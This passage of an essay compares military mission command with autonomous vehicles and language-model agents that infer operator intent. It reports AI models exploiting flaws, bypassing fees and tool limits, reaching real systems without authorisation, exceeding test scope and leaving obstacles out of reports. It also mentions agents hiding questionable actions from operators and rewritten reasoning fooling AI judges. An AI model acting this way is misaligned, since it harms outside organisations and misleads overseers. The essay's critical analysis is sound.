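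They think testers can still support narrower claims, such as that an agent is competent at a particular job under stated conditions, and they want the evidence to expire after a set time. Such claims can leave room for a change of objective. If testers have tried a vehicle on both bridges and fords, its operator has some reason to let it switch from one to the other, but much less reason to let it abandon both and attack a headquarters.

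### Trust in both directions

Hepworth and colleagues accept that a machine cannot trust its commander. He can develop confidence in the machine, but he gets nothing back.

The missing half, the subordinate's trust in the commander, matters less than it seems to, because designers can partly replace what it does. Trust lets a captain report bad news and risk a mistake without worrying about her career, and a machine has no career to worry about. Trust also leads her to give an odd order the benefit of the doubt, since she assumes her commander has reasons she can't see. A machine needs a substitute for that assumption, and its designers could, for example, make it treat an unexplained order as evidence that the operator has information it lacks.

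People may trust a machine for poor reasons. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that always follows the platoon sergeant. The soldiers decide that it likes him, but it follows him because a quirk in its reward function makes it favour familiar data. Kott and Alberts raise the more serious problem that an intruder could tamper with what a machine perceives. The commander could then have good reasons to trust a vehicle that no longer behaves as it did.

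Aha worked with Michael Floyd and others on a partial substitute called inverse trust, in which an agent estimates how far its operator trusts it. The agent can't hand him a questionnaire in the middle of a mission, so it relies on what he does. In a simple version, the estimate rises when the agent completes a task and falls when it fails or the operator interrupts it:

estimated trust = Σ (weight of event × effect of event)

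The effect is +1 for a success and −1 for a failure or an interruption. Suppose a success has a weight of 1 and an interruption has a weight of 3. After four successes and one interruption, the estimate is 4 − 3 = 1. If the estimate drops below a threshold, the agent changes how it works, perhaps by driving more slowly or keeping farther from obstacles. The agent also stores a record of which changes satisfied earlier operators who reacted in similar ways.

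This is a sensible way to learn an operator's unstated preferences about method, but it would be a bad way to decide how much freedom an agent deserves. An operator may fail to interrupt because he is busy, asleep or out of radio range, and the agent would count each uninterrupted success in its own favour. It might also learn to avoid interruptions by doing questionable things where he can't see them. Designers could reasonably use a low estimate to make an agent more cautious, but they shouldn't use a high one to widen its authority.

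### Shared understanding and what the interface shows

Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that reorders priorities between several levels of command as a campaign develops. An outside observer could not tell whether it did so because new intelligence had arrived or because it had misread the commander's intent.

A captain's march to the ford is just as ambiguous to someone watching from a distance, but her commander can radio her and ask what she is doing. Designers of transparency interfaces try to give the operator of a machine a similar answer. Under one model that Hepworth and colleagues recommend, Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency, the display has three levels. The first covers what the agent is doing and its current goal, the second its reasons, and the third what it expects to happen and how uncertain it is. An unmanned vehicle at the river might show:

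- Goal: block the ford.
- Reason: the bridge is down and trucks are crossing upstream.
- Expected result: most of the trucks stopped, with no information about other crossings.

The last line could be the most useful to a commander who has just heard about a floating bridge.

In the studies that Richard and colleagues review, such displays generally help people understand the situation and rely on automation at the right times. But some displays add to the operator's mental work, and the effects vary between tasks. An explanation can also make people rely on a system too much by making its advice sound plausible. AI programs that judge other agents have a similar weakness. In one study, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent.

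In 2017 Kott and Alberts expected machines to have a hard time explaining themselves. Language models can now do so fluently, so an operator has to worry about whether the explanation is true. What the vehicle does next, or a forecast it made earlier, is better evidence than the explanation itself, and the operator can check the explanation against either.

The commander can also test the machine beforehand, and much more thoroughly than he can test a captain. A captain has time for only a few of the "what if" questions that Shattuck recommended, but a simulation can put software through thousands of scenarios with a ruined bridge. Devitt (2023), a philosopher and cognitive scientist whose chapter is also titled *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests adjusting the simulation's speed to suit the people watching, slowing down a cyber-defence system that reacts in milliseconds and speeding up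 an underwater vehicle that does almost nothing for weeks.

A machine that passes such tests has acted as though it understood the intent. Hepworth and colleagues point out that researchers who measure shared understanding between people and machines have so far measured only the human side, mostly with questionnaires. They have no agreed definition of the machine's side, let alone a measure of it. Until they do, the commander would be wise to treat good test results as evidence only about the situations tested.

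### Reporting

A machine ought to be better at reporting than Guderian or François, because software can record every change to its goals and send the record whenever it has a communications link.

But an operator can miss the one fact he needs in a complete record. Devitt suggests that autonomous platforms should compress uneventful stretches of time and draw attention to changes and ambiguities, and gives the Bluebottle, an Australian surveillance vessel, as an example. A report is also most useful while the operator can still act on it, and whether he can depends on how many other reports he is reading. Richard and colleagues imagine an officer who approves a system's proposals to move units around a theatre. The system sets the pace, so he has the least time for each proposal when the fighting is heaviest. If he approves nearly everything, the system is in effect making the decisions.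 Richard and colleagues want armies to record how often officers reject proposals, and why.

The same problem affects the American practice of announcing an intention and then acting unless the commander forbids it. A commander has a fair chance to say no when one captain does this, but may not when 50 vehicles do it at once.

Lost messages are harder to deal with. In Hepworth and colleagues' story, the commander tells the vehicle to notify him, with a recommendation, of any detour that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour of 7 per cent, and the vehicle takes it even though its message fails to get through. The vehicle did well if the 5 per cent was a point at which to report, because it tried to report and then served the purpose, but it broke its orders if the 5 per cent was a constraint. Hepworth and colleagues treat it as both, describing the detour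 as beyond the "allowable limit" and as proper initiative.

They approve of a vehicle that relaxes some of its constraints when communications fail. This is risky, since an enemy could then loosen the constraints by jamming the vehicle's communications. A captain whose radio fails has more freedom to choose an objective, but she still may not go to the far bank. Designers could give a machine the same rule by specifying which limits it may reconsider when it loses contact.

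### Responsibility and American policy

Responsibility is the one part of the role that a person clearly has to keep. As Pigeau and McCann pointed out, a machine can't accept responsibility, and a court-martial couldn't punish a vehicle in any way that mattered to it. If the battalion commander sends one to the river, he can let it choose between the bridge and the ford, but he has to answer for the choice.

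Devitt proposes that the commander make most of his decisions beforehand. She bases this on the advance care directive, in which a patient sets out what treatment she wants if she later becomes unable to decide. In an "advance control directive", commanders and experts would authorise a system's future actions ahead of time, without time pressure, after studying how it behaves in training and simulation. This would provide an actual agreement given before the event, as the captain's seventh premise does.

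The comparison with medicine is imperfect, because a patient decides about her own body while a commander decides about other people's lives. Devitt's conditions for moral responsibility also create a difficulty. One condition is that the person could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and a goal that nobody listed may be one that nobody foresaw. The commander could reply that he foresaw the machine choosing some unlisted goal and accepted the risk. That seems fair if he knew roughly how far it might stray. If he had no idea, he can still be at fault for sending it. Devitt leaves the legal requirements for others to work out.

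American policy on autonomous weapons also puts the duties on people. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires designers to make sure that the people in charge of such weapons can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. The Department of War, as the department now calls itself, adds that anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must do so with appropriate care. Neither rule requires a person to approve every target. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, which Devitt quotes, includes weapons that select and attack targets without further human action after activation. The human judgement can therefore come earlier, when someone decides to use the weapon, much as Devitt proposes.

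Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither this directive nor its predecessor made clear what level of judgement was "appropriate" or who would decide. The directive also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, so it wouldn't apply if a vehicle surveying mines or carrying a casualty changed its goal.

The policy may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive and, according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego wanted to know how the new version would prevent friendly fire. The government had not published it by late September, according to a Xinhua report by 谭 (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that Pentagon officials had set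 deadlines for a new command they are planning for such weapons.

Some senators want firmer rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a framework that would spell out "human judgment" and require weapons to allow for supervision, include ways for people to intervene or stop them, and record how they selected targets. The Senate's defence bill would also make the Pentagon report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. These requirements suit a tool better than a subordinate. A weapon that has lost its link can keep recording its decisions, but nobody can supervise or stop it until the link returns, and loss of contact is one of the main reasons for delegating to machines.

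### Rebel agents

Some researchers want machines that can turn down an order. Alexandra Coman and Aha call an agent a rebel if it can refuse or oppose a goal someone has assigned it. They allow for several reasons to rebel, including ethical ones, but the simplest is that the agent has information the operator doesn't.

Suppose the battalion commander orders an unmanned truck to carry ammunition across the bridge, and the truck's sensors detect a crack in one of the supports. The truck stops and sends him a picture. "Rebel" is too strong a word for this, because the truck has reported a fact that may make the order obsolete and left the decision to him. The U.S. Army wants the captain to do the same whenever she has time. Her move to the ford is bolder because she replaces the objective herself.

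Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, roboticists at Tufts University, demonstrated such an exchange in 2015. A person told a small robot on a table to walk forward, and it objected that it would go over the edge. When he promised to catch it, it walked. The robot's objection lasted only while the person seemed to have missed something or the robot lacked information. If the battalion commander replies that engineers have inspected the crack and the bridge will hold, the truck should cross, for the same reason that the captain should stay put after an informed refusal.

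A truck that still refuses is now overruling its operator rather than informing them. In a human subordinate this would be disobedience, which the manuals excuse only in special cases, such as a criminal order. People can build similar exceptions into a machine, such as preventing it from firing on a marked hospital whatever the operator says. The machine would then be obeying a constraint that someone with authority set in advance. If it refused because of a principle it had worked out for itself, neither the operator nor the people who set its constraints would have authorised the refusal, even if the principle was good.

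Objections can also be wrong. Perhaps the crack was a shadow, and the ammunition arrives late. The truck may still have been right to object. Suppose the exchange takes 10 minutes, and a collapse would block the road for 10 hours. If the commander would act on a correct warning, the truck should object whenever the chance of a collapse is above 10 in 600, or about 1.7 per cent. An agent that objected at that threshold would be wrong most of the time and still be useful. Refusing to move until someone proved the bridge safe might delay the truck for hours, so the truck would need far better evidence of danger to justify it.

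The captain would have to explain a bad objection herself, but several people are responsible for the truck's mistake. The designers answer for a detector that mistakes shadows for cracks, and the officials who approved the truck answer for accepting its error rate. The commander answers for relying on the truck if he knew about the problem, and for giving way to its objection if he had good reason to think the bridge was sound.

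If a commander overrides the truck's warning and the bridge collapses, the record will show that he was warned. He may therefore find it safer for his career to accept every objection, even the silly ones, which would give the truck a veto nobody intended. An army that wants machines to raise objections will have to protect commanders who overrule them for good reasons, as it already promises to protect subordinates who make honest mistakes.

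## Language-model agents that infer what operators want

A language-model agent with access to a company's computers can respond to a request in many more ways than an unmanned truck ordered to cross a bridge. If someone asks the agent to "sort out the backup", it might delete files, buy storage or email the head of IT, none of which the request mentions. The companies that make the models publish rules for such cases, which serve much the same purpose as an army's field manuals.

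### Objectives as incomplete contracts

No instruction covers everything. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), by computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield, compares the problem to writing contracts. People sign contracts with gaps because they fail to foresee some events, consider others too unlikely to be worth a clause, and see no use in writing down promises that a court couldn't verify. Designers who give an AI system an objective leave gaps for similar reasons: they overlook situations, save effort, or care about something the machine can't measure.

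In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room, and a vase stands in its way. The robot knocks the vase over because it has only the written objective, which doesn't mention vases. A person hired on the same terms would walk round it, even if her contract didn't mention vases, because she knows that her employer expects ordinary care and that a court would read such a duty into the agreement. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers need to give machines some access to these outside norms, so that a machine can predict what people would regard as part of the agreement.

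They take their lessons from economics and law. The parallel with mission command is an inference, though a fairly natural one, because a commander's intent also fills gaps in an order. The main difference is that a court filling gaps in a contract asks what reasonable parties would have agreed to, while the captain asks what one particular commander was trying to achieve.

Economists also study who decides what a contract leaves open. In an influential theory by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, the owner of the asset decides. If a lease doesn't specify who may repaint the barn, the landlord decides. Mission command gives some of this leftover authority to the subordinate in advance. A software agent has no such authority by default, so a folder its operator never mentioned should stay under the folder owner's control unless somebody has delegated the decision.

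The comparison with contracts is also weaker because contract theory mostly concerns people with their own interests, who may exploit a gap on purpose, while a machine can exploit one simply by pursuing its objective. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield allow for this by treating such machines separately from more capable ones, which might mislead their designers or resist correction.

### The rules OpenAI and Anthropic publish

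The latest edition of OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, came out on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The first of the new edition's five values is faithfulness to human intent. Anthropic uses its equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), to train its Claude models. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue.

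Like field manuals, both documents describe how subordinates are meant to behave. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that OpenAI admits its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

Both companies rank the people who give instructions. Anthropic names three "principals": itself, the operators who build on its models, and the users. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Spec (OpenAI, 2025) has a "chain of command" that puts OpenAI's rules and instructions first, then developers', then users'. According to Mowshowitz, the new edition leaves this order essentially unchanged.

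A model must disregard an instruction that conflicts with the wording or implied intent of a higher-level one, much as each commander's intent has to fit within the intent above it. But the captain also uses higher intents to find a new objective when her own has failed, whereas OpenAI describes its top-level rules as mostly prohibitions. These limit what a model can do for a user but give it little help in choosing an alternative.

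#### Reading the purpose behind the wording

In its new Spec, OpenAI asks models to understand the aim of each instruction before applying it, Loupia (2026) reports in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI explains that a model that follows instructions only literally fails where people need it most, in cases they did not fully anticipate. OpenAI adds that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgment with its own.

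OpenAI's solution is to let the model raise a point but leave the decision to the user. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that he may regret it. It must not treat its "prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision he has made. The stranger who paid for a car its owner had never agreed to sell made that mistake.

Askell and colleagues want Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to underlying goals and unstated standards. The U.S. Army would agree with both companies on this. Unlike them, it lets a captain who can't reach her commander drop her assigned objective based on her interpretation of what the commander wants.

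#### Filling gaps in instructions

OpenAI fills many gaps in instructions with defaults. In the 2025 edition of its Model Spec, hints as well as explicit instructions can override the weakest defaults, called guidelines. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. OpenAI set defaults because it thought models would be less predictable if they worked everything out from general principles. The defaults allow prompts to be short, as an army's standing procedures do for mission orders.

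Anthropic leaves more to Claude's judgment. Askell and colleagues want Claude to ask what a conscientious professional would do in its place, and to give operators the benefit of the doubt. If an airline tells Claude not to discuss the weather, a sensible new employee would assume the airline doesn't want to seem to predict delays. Claude should assume something similar and comply. It should need a better explanation before following instructions that could do more harm.

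Instructions sometimes leave out constraints. In an example from the new Spec that Loupia describes, a user asks ChatGPT to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. She mentioned in an earlier conversation that she is pregnant. The pregnancy may well explain the request, but ChatGPT should leave it out of the message. A model can therefore use the same knowledge to infer both her purpose and what she would want kept private.

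#### Limits on action nobody requested

In September 2025 OpenAI added a rule about scope to its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compare an agent to a consultant working under an agreed scope of work. The user must have agreed, explicitly or implicitly, to the agent's actions, subgoals and costs. The agent should also prefer reversible steps, minimize disruption, and disclose anything irreversible.

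This is stricter than the captain's position, because she can choose intermediate steps, such as taking a farmhouse on the way to the bridge, without anyone's agreement. The phrase "or implicitly" probably removes most of the difference in practice, since few users would object to an agent opening a file to edit it.

In the October 2026 edition, OpenAI forbids models from getting around a restriction through delegation or indirect action. It also moved its rule on side effects from the top level to the user level, so a user can explicitly waive it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports one view that it makes no practical difference. Anthropic says Claude should stay within what people have asked and authorised it to do. If Claude declines a task, it should say so openly rather than do a different one that nobody requested.

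#### When to stop and ask

To show the danger of not asking, OpenAI describes an agent that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop." Under the new edition, a model should check with the user when it expects that the user might not endorse the request on reflection, or when it sees an opportunity the user might want. If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover every reading where possible.

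OpenAI's rule on opportunities is nearly the reverse of the American military's. The U.S. Army requires a captain to act on an opportunity within her commander's intent if there is no time to ask, whereas OpenAI wants its models to check. An American officer who can't decide between asking and acting should act, but OpenAI told its models in 2025 to default to inaction if two top-level principles conflict.

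Askell and colleagues give more weight to the drawbacks of waiting. On a long task, Claude should look for ways to ask someone a question while it keeps working, or to make choices that people can easily see and undo. They think a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action. When Claude meets an obstacle such as a failed test or a refused permission, they say it should be suspicious of any reasoning that concludes a safeguard doesn't apply this time, and that it may simply report that it can't do the task as specified.

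The extra caution is reasonable because most office tasks can wait an hour and the operator can usually be reached by phone, whereas trucks keep crossing while the captain waits. A model's habit of acting before asking would also affect everyone who uses it, while a captain's misjudgment affects one company.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic presents its rules as an application of mission command. OpenAI uses the military phrase "chain of command", but it compares a model working autonomously to a consultant, and Anthropic compares its model to a good professional. The military comparisons are therefore an outsider's inference, whereas Hepworth and colleagues started from Australian military doctrine.

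### Whether agents notice what is missing

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats filling in incomplete instructions as a normal part of an agent's work. A model can do this safely only if it notices that something is missing, and several studies suggest that models find it harder to notice missing information than to ask for it.

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*. They had a language model shorten descriptions of real software faults, removing important details. Some agents had to repair the fault from the short version alone. Others could question a simulated user who had the full description, which improved their results by up to 74 per cent. But the agents seldom asked anything unless their instructions encouraged it, and most were bad at telling a complete description from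 an incomplete one. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got this right 84 per cent of the time. Those models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but the design separates two abilities that people easily confuse, noticing that information is missing and using it once it is supplied.

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests whether models can choose the right question to ask when a problem lacks exactly one fact. The leading models of the time did well on school mathematics but chose correctly only 40 to 50 per cent of the time in logic and planning. Models that could solve the complete problem did not always choose the right question. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent that works well from clear instructions will ask sensible questions about vague ones.

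A model may guess an operator's unstated requirements correctly, but not dependably. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) left requirements out of prompts and found that models met them anyway about 41 per cent of the time. But prompts with such gaps were twice as likely to produce worse results after a change of model or wording. A battalion commander has a similar problem when a new captain takes over, but he knows she is new, whereas a supplier may replace a model without the operator knowing. In the study, listing every requirement didn't reliably help, because the models followed long lists less well.

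In Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's tests from February 2026, which also covered unstated risks and privacy limits, the best model still passed fewer than half the tasks. Comparing this result with the 53 per cent that Shattuck and Woods found among company commanders doesn't show whether models or officers are better subordinates, because the officers faced a plan that had just collapsed, while the models had a simple request and time to explore.

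### Working around a restriction

Failing to notice a gap is one problem. An agent may also meet a clear limit and look for a way past it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups what the company found in October into four categories:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
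- It got round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to avoid limits in the tool it had for fetching web pages.

In most of the cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some involved American government websites. Anthropic reports that the real-world impact was minimal, and regards the behaviour as much less severe than the security incidents it disclosed earlier in the year.

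Claude may have understood the purpose of its task, since someone presumably wanted the data behind the fee. Its mistake was to exceed a limit in pursuing that purpose, like the captain crossing to the far bank because the ford is easier to block from there. An organisation outside the chain of command had also set this limit. Claude's operator could not have waived that organisation's fee, just as the battalion commander can't lend the captain a stretch of river that the brigade has given to someone else.

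The link-shortening cases are less clear. Some limits are deliberate, and others are accidents, such as a tool that fails on long addresses. A person who can't tell which kind she has met would ask a colleague, and an agent could do the same. It would also be useful for the agent to consider whether the person who set the limit would be annoyed to learn that the agent had bypassed it.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. Similarly, after Spicheren, Moltke stopped letting his army commanders choose their roads.

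#### When the order misdescribes the situation

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The people running the evaluations had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

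The "situation" paragraph of Claude's orders was wrong, and an officer should notice when conditions differ from those in the orders. OpenAI now has a rule, which Mowshowitz quotes, that a model should treat its side effects as real "unless explicitly instructed otherwise", even if someone has described the task as a simulation. Under that rule, the description in Claude's instructions would not have justified treating the effects as unreal. The exception could still cause trouble, because an operator who wrongly believes that a test is sealed off might tell a model to ignore side effects. It would be safer for the model to stop relying on such an instruction once it finds evidence of a real network.

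Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It later widened the search to some 481 million, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other cases as bad. This is reassuring about Anthropic's own records, but four in 481 million shouldn't be read as a failure rate, because few of those transcripts gave a model a chance to reach a real system. The search also shows that a complete record helps little until somebody looks for the right thing in it.

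In another evaluation, a model went beyond its instructions far more often. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21 per cent), in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary use.

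The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks did not fall, although the model often called an attack harmful when researchers asked about it separately. An agent can therefore give the right answer about a limit in a backbrief and still cross it during the task.

Training may reduce such behaviour. After its own agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether models exceed their permitted scope when a task is hard or impossible. OpenAI found that, without the safeguards it uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases and the newer GPT-6 Astra in none. That is a large improvement on the kind of task where a subordinate is most tempted to cheat. A rate of zero in a test does not rule out failures, since a model that overstepped in 3 per cent of cases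 would have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 100 cases without overstepping.

#### Obstacles that agents leave out of their reports

An agent can stay within every limit and still report poorly on its work. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI found that its two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

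A subordinate fails in the duty to report when an omission leaves the commander with a false belief, even if everything in the report is true. A captain who occupies a ruined bridge and radios only that the site is secure lets her commander go on believing that the river is closed to the enemy. Similarly, if an agent can't find the file of March figures and writes a sales summary without mentioning the gap, the reader will assume that March is included, and can't decide whether to find the file or postpone the summary.

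The omission may also hide a change of objective. An agent that can't find the March figures might estimate them or summarise the other months instead. Either could be sensible, but the operator can't approve or reverse a choice he doesn't know about.

OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. The German army made a similar fix when it included the duty to report in its 1933 manual. An agent might still fail to report without a written reminder, so operators who build their own agents should test for this.

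### An agent with a full disk

Suppose an operator tells an agent at 11 p.m., "Delete the logs older than 30 days so that tonight's backup can finish." The backup starts at 2 a.m. and needs 120 gigabytes of free space. Only 30 are free, and the agent finds that deleting the old logs would free just 10 more. A 600-gigabyte folder called "exports", which belongs to the sales team, takes up most of the disk. The agent's account happens to have permission to delete it.

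The assigned task can't achieve its purpose, because the backup would still be 80 gigabytes short with the old logs gone. Under the departure checklist, the agent has a trigger and a clear purpose, and no written constraint mentions the exports folder. But it also has a neighbour, the sales team, which is counting on its files staying where they are. The table applies the published rules and the checklist to what the agent might do.

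| Action | What the agent may do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Measure folders and look up who owns them | Do it | It changes nothing and the task requires it |
| Delete logs older than 30 days | Do it | The operator asked for it |
| Move the exports folder to another disk | Propose it | Someone can undo it, but the sales team's programs may stop working |
| Back up everything except the exports folder | Propose it | The operator would get a different backup from the one he expects |
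| Delete newer logs | Leave them alone | The operator set the limit at 30 days |
| Delete the exports folder | Leave it alone | It belongs to someone else and nobody could restore it |
| Use an administrator's password it has found | Leave it alone | This would get round a restriction |

An agent that cared only about finishing the backup would delete the exports folder, because that would free plenty of space. But backups are meant to prevent data loss, and the newest files in that folder may not exist anywhere else until tonight's backup has run, so deleting them could destroy the data the backup is supposed to protect. The agent can see this only if it considers the purpose one level above the one in its instructions, as the captain does when she asks why the battalion wants the town cut off.

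The operator's permission might not be enough either. Under agency law he can't pass on authority he lacks, so if it's up to the sales team whether to keep or delete the folder, the agent needs the team's agreement.

The earlier comparison of delay with the risk of a mistake supports the same conclusion. Suppose a missed backup costs £300 in staff time and extra risk, and losing the exports would cost £50,000 if the team still needs them. Deleting without asking is then worthwhile only if the chance that the team needs them is below 300 in 50,000, or 0.6 per cent, and an agent that has known about the folder for five minutes can't be that sure they aren't needed.

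Moving the folder is harder to judge. If there is a 20 per cent chance of breaking a program that would cost £500 to repair, the expected harm is £100, less than the cost of a missed backup, so moving it would probably be prudent. A captain who couldn't reach her battalion might act on a calculation like this, but the agent has no authority to do so, since the operator asked for old logs to be removed and said nothing about other people's files. Under OpenAI's rule, the agent needs at least implicit agreement to a new subgoal, and it is hard to find any in an instruction about logs.

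The agent may delete the old logs, but it can't undo the deletion, and deleting them no longer solves the problem. With three hours left, it would do better to ask the operator first and delete them shortly before 2 a.m. if he hasn't replied. He may prefer to keep them now that he knows how little space they take up.

Suppose the agent finds a text file in the exports folder that reads "temporary, safe to delete". Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, text that a model finds through its tools has no authority by default. The note is some evidence that the folder isn't valuable, but it may be three years old, or an intruder may have put it there. The agent should quote the note to the operator and let him decide how much weight to give it.

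If nobody answers by 2 a.m., the agent should let the backup fail. Failure would be a poor result at the river, but here the operator can run the backup again in the morning. Moving the folder is much easier to defend if the disk is also reporting hardware errors and may not survive the night. An operator who would want that should say so in advance: "If the logs aren't enough, move the exports to the second disk and tell the sales team." He can get the sales team to agree to this once, and the agent will then be authorized to pursue a goal it could otherwise only suggest.

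The agent also has to decide what to report when it finishes. "I deleted the old logs as requested" is true but would leave the operator thinking he has a backup. A better message would be: "I deleted 10 gigabytes of old logs, but the backup failed because the disk was still 80 gigabytes short. The sales team's exports folder takes up 600 gigabytes, and I haven't touched it. Moving it to the second disk would free enough space, if the team agrees."
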